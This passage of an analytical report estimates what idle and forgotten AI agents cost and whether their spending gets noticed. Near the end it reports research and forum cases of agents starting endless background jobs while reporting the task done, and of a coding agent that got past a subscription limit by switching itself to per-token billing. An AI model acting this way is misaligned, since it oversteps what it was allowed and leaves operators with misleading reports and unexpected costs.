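| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $40 | $582 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $81 | $1,164 |

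These figures leave out hosting, tools and discounts. The DeepSeek row assumes peak times are the 35 hours a week listed in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* for the previous version of the model.

The choice of model changes the cost by a factor of 80. The three cheapest models each cost less than the $4 server.

The two token counts roughly match the estimates in OpenClaw's earlier documentation, where a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens if it includes the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts a fresh session. Heartbeats included the history by default, and the new "Proactive check" also runs in the agent's main conversation, so the right-hand column may be closer to what a long-used agent sends with default settings.

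Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a fivefold price increase for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so the monthly cost of a Haiku agent rises from about $15 to $73 when its history pushes prompts past that length. GPT-6 Luna's lower price applies up to 272,000 tokens.

### Why an idle agent may cost more

The idle case assumes one model call per heartbeat. An agent that checks an inbox and a calendar needs several, because each step is a separate call, and each call resends everything before it. With four calls per heartbeat, the monthly cost for Opus 5.5 rises from $40 to at least $161, not counting the text of any emails.

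Tool descriptions also count as input. Anthropic's browser tools add about 6,600 tokens to a request, which would raise the Opus figure from $40 to $78 even if the agent never opened the browser.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens. An extra 1,000 output tokens per heartbeat would add about $29 a month with Opus 5.5. The amount of reasoning depends heavily on the settings. When Willison asked GPT-6.2 Astra to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" setting and 88.71 cents at "max".

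One web search per heartbeat would cost $14.40 a month. Reading one average web page each time, which Anthropic puts at about 2,500 tokens, would add another $14.40 with Opus 5.5.

The cost of running code depends on the provider. OpenAI charges $0.03 for a 20-minute session on its smallest hosted machine, so opening one at each of the month's 1,440 heartbeats would cost $43.20, or $10.80 if the sessions qualify for the five-minute minimum. Anthropic also has a five-minute minimum, but 1,440 five-minute sessions would cost nothing, because they total 120 hours and every organisation gets 1,550 free hours a month.

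Anthropic can also host the agent, for $0.08 an hour plus tokens. It charges the hourly fee only while the agent is working, so hosting would cost $0.96 a month for 1,440 heartbeats of 30 seconds each, and $57.60 for an agent that worked continuously for 30 days.

### How cached input lowers the cost

Most of what an agent sends is the same each time. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that if a request starts with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the server can reuse its earlier work on them. This is called *prompt caching*. The cost of a call that reuses stored text is:

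cost per call = cached tokens × cached price + new input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for Opus 5.5, a twentieth of the normal input price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same $0.20 for Fable, a fortieth of its normal price. But storing the text costs extra, at 1.25 times the input price for five minutes or twice the input price for an hour.

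The storage time matters a lot for an agent that wakes only occasionally. The next table assumes Opus 5.5 and 100,000 input tokens per call, of which 99,000 are the same every time.

| Caching | Time between heartbeats | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | $582 |
| Five-minute cache | 30 minutes | $724 |
| One-hour cache | 30 minutes | $41 |
| One-hour cache | 55 minutes | $23 |
| One-hour cache | Just over an hour | $576 |

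With the five-minute cache, the stored text expires before every call, so the customer keeps paying to store it and never gets the discount. The same happens with the one-hour cache if the heartbeats are slightly more than an hour apart. Each use keeps the stored text available, so waking the agent every 55 minutes would cost about 4% as much as waking it every 61 minutes. OpenClaw's *Technical reference* recommends a 55-minute heartbeat for this reason.

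OpenAI stores text for either 30 minutes or 12 hours. A 30-minute heartbeat falls at the end of the shorter period, so a call that starts a few seconds late could miss the discount on stored text.

An agent that resends 100,000 tokens can cost $41 or $724 a month on the same model and schedule, so the number of calls alone is a poor basis for estimating cost.

### What operators have measured

Few operators have published a full monthly bill for an ordinary personal agent. Most published accounts describe how someone reduced an unexpectedly high cost, so they probably overrepresent badly configured agents.

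ClawdBytes' *How we cut OpenClaw Opus costs 80 percent* (2026) describes an agent whose stored text expired whenever a conversation paused for five minutes. The operators switched to longer storage, shortened the files that the agent read each time and moved routine work from Opus to a cheaper model. The cost of a session fell from $2.08 to $0.17, but the first session included three tasks and the second only one. If the tasks were similar in size, the cost per task fell 75%, from about $0.69 to $0.17. We can't tell from these two sessions how much each change saved, because the operators made several at once.

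Another OpenClaw user had already made the heartbeat less frequent, but the bill barely changed because, according to the usage logs, every scheduled job and group-chat reply was resending a conversation that had been growing for days or weeks. OpenClaw shortened conversations only when they neared the model's limit, which was so high that none ever had. The user set a lower limit, removed some duplicated work, reduced the heartbeat to once a day and restarted the conversations.

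The agent used about 2.2 million tokens over 14 calls on the day before the changes, and 256,000 tokens over seven calls on the first full day after. Shorter conversations reduced token use more than fewer calls did, since the number of calls halved while the average call shrank by more than three-quarters, from about 157,000 tokens to 37,000.

The comparison covers only one day before the restart and one day just after it, when conversations were at their shortest. The new limit is 500 kilobytes, or about 125,000 tokens by Anthropic's rough guide for web pages, so the calls could grow most of the way back to their earlier size before OpenClaw shortens anything.

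The user didn't publish a dollar amount. At Opus 5.5 prices, 2.2 million input tokens a day would cost $264 a month without caching and about $13 if every token were cached. Most of the tokens were cached, so the cost would probably have been closer to $13. After the changes, the range would be about $1.50 to $31 a month.

Vendors' estimates for busier agents are much higher. Railway's example agent makes ten calls per task, averaging 11,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, each task costs about $0.40. The agent would cost about $12 a month at one task a day and $6,000 at 500 tasks a day. OpenAI estimates that its coding agent, Codex, costs an average of $100 to $200 a month per developer, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*.

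### Subscriptions and free allowances

Some agents run on a flat subscription instead of per-token billing. Anthropic's *Pricing* page for personal plans listed Claude Pro at $20 a month in March 2026, or $17 a month if paid annually. Anthropic limits subscribers' usage per week and, on most plans, per five-hour period. A heartbeat uses some of that allowance but doesn't change the price.

An agent on a subscription therefore adds nothing to the bill if the user pays $20 a month to use Claude themselves. If they keep the subscription only for the agent, the agent costs the full $20, even in a month when it does nothing.

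Subscriptions can also include far more use than the same money would buy at per-token prices. According to Tom's Hardware, a $200 Codex subscription provided roughly $5,000 to $6,000 worth of use in the spring of 2026.

Willison reports that in October, Anthropic and OpenAI also began giving customers on their $100, $200 and $500 plans credit for programs billed by the token, equal to the price of the plan. That credit would cover an idle agent using 6,000 tokens per call on any model in the earlier table, including the $81 one.

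Google gives developers free input and output tokens on certain models, within limits. Willison identifies Gemini 4 Hydrogen as the current model for this free access. If 48 short calls a day fit within the limits, the $15 in the table falls to zero, and an agent running on a computer the user already owns would cost only electricity.

### Rented GPUs and owned hardware

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes it for other people to run. Anyone who runs one on a rented GPU pays by the hour, however few tokens it processes. At the DigitalOcean prices given earlier, a machine running all month costs about $550 with a small GPU, $3,200 with one H100 and more than $25,000 with eight H100s.

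Renting a GPU for one idle agent makes little financial sense. The cheapest machine costs almost 14 times as much as running the idle agent on Opus 5.5, and it can run only fairly small models. The Chinese company Moonshot promised to release its large model Kimi K3.1 Pro as open weights by 4 November, but a model of that class would probably need several large GPUs. Moonshot's own service charges $2 and $10 per million tokens, or about $20 a month for the idle agent. Renting a GPU makes more sense for a company that keeps it busy with many agents or has to keep its data private.

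On owned hardware, the only continuing cost is electricity. A small computer that draws 10 watts uses 7.3 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs $1.46 at an assumed price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. A desktop with a GPU that averages 100 watts would cost $14.60. The household electricity bill includes this cost but doesn't list it separately.

Users can also combine these arrangements. OpenClaw's earlier documentation suggested running heartbeats on a small model on the user's own computer and keeping the paid model for actual requests. Model charges would then fall to zero whenever the user stopped making requests.

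### The $1.3 million month

The OpenClaw project itself has published one of the largest bills for AI agents. In May 2026, Steinberger posted a screenshot showing $1,305,088.81 of spending on OpenAI's models over 30 days. OpenAI, which he had joined in February, paid the bill. According to Tom's Hardware, a team of three was running about 100 Codex agents that reviewed proposed code, looked for security flaws, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. Some also attended meetings and began writing features that people mentioned.

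The agents made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens, at a cost of about $13,000 per agent. The average request used about 79,000 tokens and cost 17 cents. Each agent made roughly 2,500 requests a day, compared with 48 for an agent whose only requests are heartbeats.

Much of the cost came from Codex's "Fast Mode". Steinberger said the bill would have been about $300,000 without it, or $3,000 per agent. Tom's Hardware calculates that about 60 of the $200 subscriptions, $12,000 in total, would have provided the same amount of use.

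The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* calls the bill the most concrete public figure for autonomous coding at this scale. People kept giving these agents work and a team member was posting the total online, so the bill doesn't show what a forgotten agent costs.

### What happens to the cost when the user leaves?

An agent's scheduled work continues after the user stops using the agent. OpenClaw's *Automations* describes a scheduler that saves each job and wakes the agent at the right time. The scheduler can send the result to a chat or another program, or not send it.

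Suppose someone uses an agent on Opus 5.5 for ten tasks a day, each the size of Railway's example. The agent also runs a heartbeat with 6,000 input tokens every half hour and one daily job the same size as a task.

| | While in use | After the user leaves |
|---|---|---|
| User's requests | $162 | $0 |
| Heartbeats | $40 | $40 |
| Daily job | $16 | $16 |
| Hosting | $4 | $4 |
| Total per month | $222 | $60 |

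The cost falls by almost three-quarters and then stays steady as long as each call remains the same size, which depends on how the program stores conversations.

Hermes, another persistent agent, starts every scheduled job in a fresh session with no conversation history, according to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*. OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks* describes the same option, as well as sessions that keep their history between runs.

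If the history stays, even an agent that finds nothing to do can become more expensive. Suppose each heartbeat adds 300 tokens to the conversation, made up of a 100-token instruction and a 200-token reply. Without caching, the first month on Opus 5.5 would cost:

| Conversation history | Input tokens in the last call | Cost of heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Starts fresh each time | 6,000 | $40 |
| Resets once a day | 20,100 | $81 |
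| Never resets | 437,700 | $1,284 |

With a one-hour cache, the last figure falls to about $73. OpenClaw limits the growth by shortening a conversation when it nears the model's limit, which is a million tokens for Opus 5.5. Even so, input alone would cost about $5,760 a month near that limit without caching, or $288 if nearly all of it were cached.

It's unclear whether an abandoned OpenClaw agent would reach that point. *Session management compaction*, a copy of the program's documentation from early 2026, describes a daily reset at 4 a.m. that takes effect when the next message arrives. The conversation stays short if a heartbeat counts as a message, but if only the user's messages count, the reset never happens after the user leaves. According to the later documentation, heartbeats don't extend a session's life, which makes a reset more likely. However, the user who examined the logs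 still found sessions that had been growing for weeks.

An agent's stored notes can grow too. Railway warns that input tends to increase over months as agents collect tools, instructions and memory files. A user who has left no longer adds to these, but an OpenClaw agent can still edit a scheduled job's notes during a run, and OpenClaw includes those notes in later calls.

The provider can also change the cost. Google set the price of Gemini 4 Argon to double on 1 December, which raises the cost of an untouched idle agent from $20 to $40 a month. In September, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash but kept the old name working, so according to Yotta Labs, requests for the old model now go to V4.1 Flash. That would have cut an idle agent's monthly cost from about $2.53 to $1.77.

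## Would the cost of a forgotten agent be noticed?

A person who pays their own bill would probably notice an agent that costs several hundred dollars a month, and might notice one that costs $50. In a large company, even $1,500 a month would probably go unnoticed. Nobody seems to have measured this for agents, so these estimates combine the cost of agents with people's reactions to the cost of servers, databases and other services.

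### Four agents on three bills

An agent that costs $5 a month could be idling on a cheap model and a small server. One that costs $50 could be idling on Claude Opus 5.5. At $700, an agent on the same model might be resending a long conversation every half hour without the discount for cached text. At $1,500, the conversation might also still be growing.

The table adds each agent's cost to three monthly bills: a person's $50, a firm's $30,000 and a company's $3.5 million. The alert column applies AWS's default rule and assumes the agent's charges appear on a service the customer already uses. The break-even column uses the earlier examples of $5 for a sole user, $50 for a firm that can find the owner easily, and $150 to $300 for a company that can't.

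| Other spending | Agent | Share of bill | Default AWS alert? | Above break-even price? | Closest documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, $50 | $5 | 9% | No | About equal | Student's $12 server, noticed when credit ran out |
| | $50 | 50% | Very unlikely | Yes | Young's $50 project, up to 2 years; Brabban's $65 connections, weeks |
| | $700 | 93% | Likely | Yes | Ray's $975 servers, noticed at the first bill |
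| | $1,500 | 97% | Likely | Yes | Ray's again |
| Firm, $30,000 | $5 | 0.02% | No | No | None |
| | $50 | 0.2% | Very unlikely | About equal | None |
| | $700 | 2.3% | Only if the service normally costs under $1,750 | Yes | Fathom's $583 logs, seen but left in place |
| | $1,500 | 4.8% | Only if the service normally costs under $3,750 | Yes | $4,000 search servers, found in a cost review |
| Company, $3.5 million | $5 | 0.0001% | No | No | None |
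| | $50 | 0.001% | Very unlikely | No | None |
| | $700 | 0.02% | Very unlikely | Yes | None |
| | $1,500 | 0.04% | Very unlikely | Yes | None |

The shares are simple arithmetic. The alert column follows from AWS's published rule, although AWS doesn't say how long a steady cost keeps counting as unusual. The break-even column is weaker because its inputs are invented. The cases are real, but none involves a forgotten agent. The nearest case for the company is a group of test machines that an anomaly tool found within a day, but they cost $98,000 a month.

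The alert column probably makes forgotten agents look easier to catch than they are, because AWS sends an alert when a cost is new and the agent's user still knows about it. In the earlier example, the cost falls from $222 to $60 a month when the user leaves, and AWS sends no message about the remaining $60.

Customers who buy tokens directly from Anthropic have a cap instead. If all of the agent's cost were for tokens, a $500 cap would stop the $700 agent on about the 22nd of each month and the $1,500 agent on about the 10th. Both would start again on the 1st, so the person would pay $500 a month, still ten times their usual bill. If the agent runs on a flat subscription that the person also uses, they can't detect it from the price.

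### What companies can see of their AI spending

The results for the firm and the company depend on whether anyone can separate one agent's cost from the rest of the AI bill. Surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies can't, though most of these surveys come from businesses that sell a solution to this problem.

CloudZero (2026), which sells cost-management software, and the research company Benchmarkit surveyed 475 people, mostly senior leaders at software and financial companies. They found that 78% of companies include AI in their overall cloud costs. While 55% track costs by product, only 22% track them by transaction. In a company that tracks only by product, a forgotten agent's cost would be mixed with the cost of everything else the product uses.

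KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries can fully see what their AI costs to run. KPMG is an accounting firm that sells advice on AI. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), another 42% described the costs as somewhat visible, 13% saw them only after billing, and 8% called them largely invisible.

A company can have a monitoring dashboard and still lack a full view of its costs. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), a US survey of 204 leaders at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, found that 66% had monitoring dashboards but only 26% had full, real-time visibility. In the technology industry, 54% of leaders could fully see their costs, compared with 31% in banking and 4% in asset management and private equity.

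The market research company IDC surveyed enterprises in July. IDC's *The Agent Economy Is Scaling Faster Than It Can Be Metered* (2026) puts average spending on agents at $117,558 a month among those that know their costs. The average organisation runs about 11 agent workflows, which implies roughly $10,700 a month for each. An agent costing $50 a month would account for about 0.5% of a workflow's cost, and one costing $1,500 about 14%. But only 45.4% of organisations have real-time dashboards that show cost by workflow, and an agent that nobody registered may not appear on them.

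Noticing an increase is also easier than finding its cause. For *State of AI in FinOps* (2026), Harness, which sells cost-management software, surveyed 700 engineering leaders and practitioners at companies with at least 1,000 employees. It asked how long they would need to find the source if their AI spending doubled overnight. 20% said they could do it within hours, while 40% would need a day, 32% a week, and 8% longer, if they found it at all. A forgotten agent would presumably be harder to trace, because it doesn't cause a sudden doubling.

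The break-even price depends heavily on these answers. If tracing an agent took one person eight hours at $75 an hour, with the other inputs as in the starting example, the break-even price would be $200 a month. If it took 40 hours, the break-even price would be $1,000, and the $700 agent would no longer be worth investigating. These are upper estimates, because a search that lasts a week rarely takes up someone's whole week.

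Harness also found that 52% of respondents had no clear owner for AI costs and 42% reviewed them only quarterly. Under a quarterly review, a $700-a-month agent could cost $2,100 before anyone was due to check. All of these surveys record what people believe about their own company, and some of the published figures are inconsistent. For example, Harness gives the share of organisations that fully enforce their AI cost policies as both 47% and 13%.

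Some companies don't know which agents they have, let alone what each one costs. In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% had found agents they didn't know about, according to The Paypers (2026). Token Security, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the survey. PPC Land describes an audit by the AI software company Dataiku that found more than 400 agents at a client whose chief information officer had expected about 40.

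But an agent can exist without costing anything. *Pricing a Ghost Agent* (2026), a post by Kovrr, which sells risk estimates, warns that counting dormant agents inflates the estimated cost and recommends measuring how often each agent runs. Neither the survey nor the audit report includes data on how often agents run.

### Why an agent might go unnoticed

Lyzr's *How to Find Orphaned LLM Spend in Your Cloud Bill* (2026) comes closest to arguing that abandoned AI systems persist because of their price. Lyzr, which sells a platform for building agents, says a forgotten small server can run for years because it costs so little, but a forgotten GPU machine can't. It also describes abandoned AI spending as "a flat line that never decreases", which anomaly tools treat as normal.

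Lyzr focuses mostly on expensive resources, such as GPUs and reserved model capacity. An idle agent's cost is closer to that of the small server. It also resembles the cheapest item on Lyzr's list, a scheduled job whose output nobody uses. Such a job succeeds every night, so no error draws attention to it, and Lyzr rates it the hardest to trace to an owner.

Lyzr recommends looking for waste by sorting AI spending by cost and starting at the top. This is a sensible way to save money, but it leaves a $50 agent near the bottom of the list.

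Some agents that still do work are cheap too. Kilo, which hosts OpenClaw agents, says in *The Cost of Always-On Agents is Less Than You Might Think* that $10 pays for about 20 to 150 tasks, so an abandoned job that runs once a day would cost $2 to $15 a month. Kilo has an interest in making agents look cheap, but its range is consistent with the earlier example of a daily job that cost $16 a month using an expensive model.

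The bills around these agents are growing. In the Harness survey, 80% of respondents said AI spending had risen in the previous six months. IDC found that 67% of enterprises had exceeded their budget for agents by more than 10% in the past year. On IDC's average bill, a 10% overrun is more than $10,000 a month, about the cost of seven of the $1,500 agents. Someone trying to explain an overrun of that size has little reason to start with a $50 agent.

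Overspending may also have become too common to prompt a search. In a McKinsey survey, 93% of respondents said they had exceeded their AI budgets (*Burning through the AI budget*, 2026). Harness found that 45% of organisations had unexpected cost increases frequently or constantly, and argues that people stop reacting to them. That is plausible, but Harness's survey didn't test how people react.

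### Has anyone found a forgotten agent?

No published case appears to document both how long an agent ran after its user left and what it cost. In *Kill your ghost agents*, Domanic, the head of AI at the training company Section, writes that forgotten agents are quickly becoming the largest source of wasted spending on AI models, but he gives no figures or examples. The identity-software company 1Kosmos also warns that agents left behind by departing staff can keep spending until someone notices the trend, but its example is hypothetical.

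The closest thing to a real case is an anonymous forum post, *Taming Orphaned AI Agents* (BugBounty_Leo, 2026), which describes an automated code reviewer that was still running six months after its developer left the company. The post doesn't give a cost or specify which model, if any, the program used. BugBounty_Leo had been looking for accounts with too much access, not for wasted money.

Building in the Open's *$10 a day for a switch I thought I turned off* describes a better-documented case of a scheduled AI job, although its owner hadn't left. The background job called a model every hour and cost about $10 a day, or $300 a month. The owner remembered switching it off, but had done so only in their own copy of the code, and an older version was still running online. The bill eventually revealed the problem. The post doesn't say how long that took, so it shows that someone can catch a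 steady cost of $300 a month but not how quickly.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes hypothetical agents that outlive their owners. They earn cryptocurrency and pay for their own computing, so they stop only when their money runs out. A low running cost would help such an agent last longer by stretching its money. But nobody would receive a bill, so we can learn little about cost salience from this scenario.

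The claim about agents therefore relies on separate evidence from model list prices, cases of forgotten servers and surveys of AI spending. Each source is reasonably informative on its own, but an agent may not behave like a server with the same monthly cost.

### Why an agent's cost might give it away

An idle server costs the same every month, but an agent can start doing more and cost more as a result. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat service and their own servers, then had 20 researchers interact with them for two weeks. When one researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file, the agent started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete.

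In another test, two agents told to answer each other's messages did so for about an hour. One of them also created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. Even an agent told simply to check email and respond when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly.

Only some of these loops raise the bill. The two background programs ran on the agent's server, so on a fixed-price machine they would have added nothing. Extra model calls cost money, and the charges can add up quickly. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a coding agent that reached the limit of a flat subscription and then wrote a program that used per-token billing. The program made 1,917 requests on 19 July and cost $453, about as much as a $50-a-month agent costs in nine months.

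Companies also began to examine AI spending much more closely in 2026. According to PointFive (2026), a vendor that compiled figures from several surveys, the Linux Foundation reports that 98% of teams that manage cloud costs now manage AI costs too, up from 31% in 2024. KPMG found that 49% of organisations had delayed or scaled back agents because the costs began to outweigh the benefits. Uber's engineers used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and the company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on coding agents, according to Consulting.us' *As AI usage matures, leaders facing pressure to show ROI*.

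Not everyone has become more careful. In the Harness survey from May and June, 57% of respondents said their organisation still encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible, although an article in Fortune (2026) says this ended after Amazon's $500 million month.

### Weighing the two

The new scrutiny focuses mostly on total spending and heavy users, so it does little to expose a cheap agent. Under Uber's limit of $1,500 a month, an employee could run the $700 agent and have $800 left for other work. PPC Land reports that the advertising agency PMG limits each user to $50 a day, or about $1,500 a month. A $1,500 agent would use up either allowance, and an employee who still worked there would notice when their own requests failed.

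Cost reviews have a similar gap. KPMG found that 54% of organisations review costs when they approve an AI project, but agents are forgotten after approval. A usage budget, which 40% of organisations have, still applies then, but it would reveal a cheap agent only if it were set for that agent and close to the agent's normal cost.

Cost spikes are a better reason to expect discovery, because a loop can make even a $5 agent expensive. If 2% of forgotten agents went into a costly loop each month and somebody found each of those agents, 78% would still be undiscovered after a year. At 10% a month, 28% would be. Nobody has published how often such loops actually happen.

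The *Agents of Chaos* experiment gives some reason to think the rate is low for abandoned agents. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely created scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to. The researchers were also trying to cause failures, while an abandoned agent gets no new instructions from its user. But it may still receive emails and messages from other people, and one of those could start a loop.

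Not every company could stop such a loop quickly. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of 107 enterprises by the technology news site VentureBeat. Of these, 21% rely only on monitoring after the fact, 30% use built-in caps or throttling, and 25% have built their own software to intercept runaway agents. About a quarter send work to cheaper models, which makes a loop less expensive but doesn't stop it. These shares add up to about 100%, so if each respondent chose one answer, nearly half may have no automatic way to stop a runaway agent.

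The evidence suggests that a firm or a large company would not notice a forgotten agent that costs up to about $50 a month, as long as the cost stays steady. The $700 and $1,500 agents are harder to judge. They are worth investigating at most of the break-even prices, but companies can leave such costs in place for other reasons, as happened with Fathom's logs and the search servers. A person with a $50 monthly bill could plausibly miss a $5 agent and would probably notice a $700 one, but it is uncertain whether they would notice one that costs $50.

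### Is the threshold rising or falling?

Falling token prices make each agent cheaper, but total spending can still rise if companies use many more tokens. Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI* (2025), a vendor blog post updated in June 2026, argues that this is happening. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the research company Gartner that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. Morley's *Who sets the AI budget?* (FinOps Foundation, 2026) reports that some organisations are planning for ten to a hundred times as much AI-driven work.

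The cost of an abandoned agent on a fixed schedule wouldn't grow with the rest of the bill. Suppose an agent costs $50 a month, or 0.5% of a $10,000 AI bill. If token prices halve and the company's use grows tenfold, the bill rises to $50,000 while the agent's cost falls to $25, or 0.05% of the total. The price cut reduces both amounts by the same proportion, so the agent's share shrinks only because the company uses more tokens elsewhere.

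Growth also makes percentage-based alerts less sensitive. If all of that AI spending were on one AWS service, a new cost would have to exceed $20,000 a month to pass the 40% test, up from $4,000. The price at which an agent with a steady cost gets noticed is therefore probably rising in companies with fast-growing AI bills.

New agents may do far more work than today's, though. IDC forecasts that the number of active agents will grow nearly 80-fold from 2025, to 2.5 billion by 2030, and that their actions will grow from 48 billion a year to 459 trillion. That implies an increase from roughly 1,500 actions per agent each year to about 184,000. If token prices fell more slowly than use per agent grew, a typical agent would cost more and be easier to notice. But the forecast covers agents in use, and an agent that nobody uses could still do very little.

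The cost at which a runaway agent gets noticed is probably falling, because AWS and Google Cloud both improved their alerts for AI spending in the summer of 2026. Lyzr also recommends alerts for agents whose spending stays flat, but says almost nobody has set them up.

Better records could lower the threshold for steady agents by making them quicker to investigate. If each agent had its own access key and a named owner, someone might be able to trace its cost in ten minutes instead of a day. With the other inputs unchanged, the break-even price would fall from $200 a month to about $4, so the $5 agent would be worth checking.

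## What exposes or ends an unattended workload whatever it costs?

A cheap agent can get noticed or stop working for reasons unrelated to its price. Its owner may leave the company, the card that pays for it may expire, or the provider may retire its model. These events limit how long many cheap agents last, but common settings such as automatic top-up can remove some of the limits.

### Searching by use and ownership

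Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* describes a tool that finds neglected projects by their activity. A project is Google Cloud's container for related resources, such as a server and its database. The tool looks at each project's requests, network traffic, running machines, storage and active owners over the past 30 days, then applies two rules:

1. If a project's use is low and it has no OAuth tokens used in the past 180 days, the tool suggests deleting it. An OAuth token lets a program act on a person's account, for example to read their email.
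2. If a project's use is high but all its owners have been inactive there for 90 days or have left the company, the tool suggests assigning a new owner.

In an organisation with more than 50 projects, the tool classes the least active 10% as "low use". In a smaller one, a project qualifies only if it averages fewer than 100 requests a day, uses no service except logging and scores zero on every other measure. A running machine counts as activity, so one idle server would keep a small organisation's project off the deletion list. If a company had 1,000 projects and 300 were abandoned, the tool would suggest deleting at most 100 at a time.

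An agent that runs every half hour makes at least 48 model calls a day, sends and receives data, and may keep a server running. In a small organisation, that is too much activity for the first rule to apply. In a large one, the agent's project would probably rank above those with no activity. Reading email through an OAuth token from the same project would also prevent the tool from suggesting deletion. The second rule fits better, though Google Cloud doesn't say where high use begins. If the agent's activity counts as high use, the tool should suggest a new owner once the old one has been gone long enough.

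A new owner could then ask what the agent is for. But the rule applies only when every owner is absent. An owner who has forgotten the agent but still works in the same project counts as active, and so does a colleague who shares ownership.

Google Cloud sets each suggestion's priority by the project's most serious security problem and lists the possible saving as an additional benefit. A $5 agent with overly broad permissions could therefore rank above a $1,500 agent with well-chosen ones. An administrator has to enable the tool's API before anyone sees the suggestions. The tool covers only Google Cloud, so it can't find an agent on a DigitalOcean server.

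Google tested a prototype on its own projects in 2021. Melnyk and Inamov (2021), in *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender*, report that it cleaned up "many" of them, but they don't say how many, what the projects cost or how old they were. Some projects were hard to judge because they have little activity by design, such as one that exists only to hold a login token. Deleting the wrong project could destroy data that a live service needs.

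Melnyk and Inamov often found thousands of unattended projects at a single customer. The sports retailer Decathlon deleted 775, and its cloud security officer said nobody complained. That suggests few of the deletions were serious mistakes, although people might not miss a yearly job for months, and customers can restore a deleted project only within 30 days. The cost of the 775 projects is unknown, so this case can't show whether neglected projects tend to be cheap.

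Google's tool leaves customers to decide whether to delete an abandoned project, and providers have little financial reason to go further. The analyst Roger Kay points out in InternetNews' *Google Cloud Feature Lets Enterprises Find, Delete Abandoned Projects* that a provider can see an abandoned workload but earns money for as long as it runs.

### Alerts when something starts

AWS CloudTrail logs actions in a customer's account. According to InfoQ, it records a new server or a model call within minutes, long before the cost appears in the billing data. A team can set up an alert for every new server or only for large ones. In the DN42 case, such an alert could have reached the operator while the agent was still duplicating its servers.

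A creation alert works at any price, but it doesn't help with a server that is already running. Starting a server creates one log entry, so the server can then sit idle for years without triggering the alert again. Like an anomaly alert, the alert also arrives while the owner still knows what the server is for.

Unlike an idle server, an agent creates a new entry with each model call. But an alert for every call would send 1,440 messages a month for an agent that only checks for work, and people would soon ignore them. An alert for large machines would miss the agent's $4 server.

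### When a payment fails

An expired card is one of the most common reasons for a declined payment, according to AWS. Providers don't necessarily switch everything off at once when a payment fails. The table compares the rules in DigitalOcean's *Late Payments*, AWS's guide to suspended accounts, Microsoft's *Resolve past due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription*, Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* and Alibaba Cloud's payment guide.

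| Provider | What happens to running workloads | If the bill stays unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | They keep running at first, then DigitalOcean powers them down | It may delete them, with no fixed timetable |
| AWS | They become unavailable when AWS suspends the account | AWS closes the account 30 days after suspension, and the closure becomes permanent 60 days later |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft cancels the service | It deletes the data 90 days later |
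| Google Cloud | Google Cloud may stop them until a payment succeeds | It may eventually remove some resources |
| Alibaba Cloud | They keep running for a 15-day grace period | Alibaba Cloud can release the resources permanently |

The 30 days at AWS start when it suspends the account, and it can take a long time to do that. Charges on the unused account described earlier built up for nine years before AWS threatened to suspend it.

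An unpaid bill can end a forgotten workload. In a comment on AWS's guide, a reader describes starting several services while studying for an AWS exam, putting the exam off and forgetting to shut the services down. The bill went unpaid and AWS suspended the account. When the reader came back a few years later for a new project, they could no longer log in.

An expired card doesn't always end a forgotten workload. DigitalOcean tries any other payment methods on file before it treats an account as past due. People who use the account for something else will probably enter a new card to keep that running, which also keeps the forgotten server on. Most people in the subscription study may well have kept paying after a card change. Card expiry also doesn't affect companies that pay by bank transfer.

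### Prepaid balances and automatic top-up

Model calls stop when a prepaid balance runs out, although OpenAI warns of a short delay. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* says all new API accounts are prepaid, and Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* says most organisations pay in advance.

Purchased credit expires after a year at both companies, except that OpenAI credit bought in Japan after 13 November 2026 lasts 180 days. Outside Japan, one purchase can therefore pay for an agent's model calls for at most:

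months = the smaller of 12 and (balance / monthly cost of model calls)

| Monthly cost of model calls | With a $10 balance | With a $100 balance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 months | 12 months, when the remaining credit expires |
| $40 | 8 days | 2.5 months |
| $582 | Half a day | 5 days |

This ending does depend on price, because cheaper agents take longer to reach it. OpenAI's default first purchase is $10, which would last the cheapest idle agent about ten months.

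Automatic top-up keeps a prepaid balance from running out for as long as the card works, as it did during Jenkins's weekend of coding. OpenAI turns it on by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing, while Anthropic customers have to turn it on themselves. Top-up can also make a cheap agent harder to notice. If the agent uses $1 of model calls a month and each top-up adds $10, the card is charged only about once every ten months. The customer is more likely to notice a failed top-up, because OpenAI sends an email about it.

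When an agent's balance for model calls runs out, its server usually keeps running because a different company bills for it. If the agent cost $5, with $4 going to the server and $1 to model calls, the owner now pays $4 for an idle server. The lower cost won't trigger a budget alert, and the owner may never learn that the agent has stopped.

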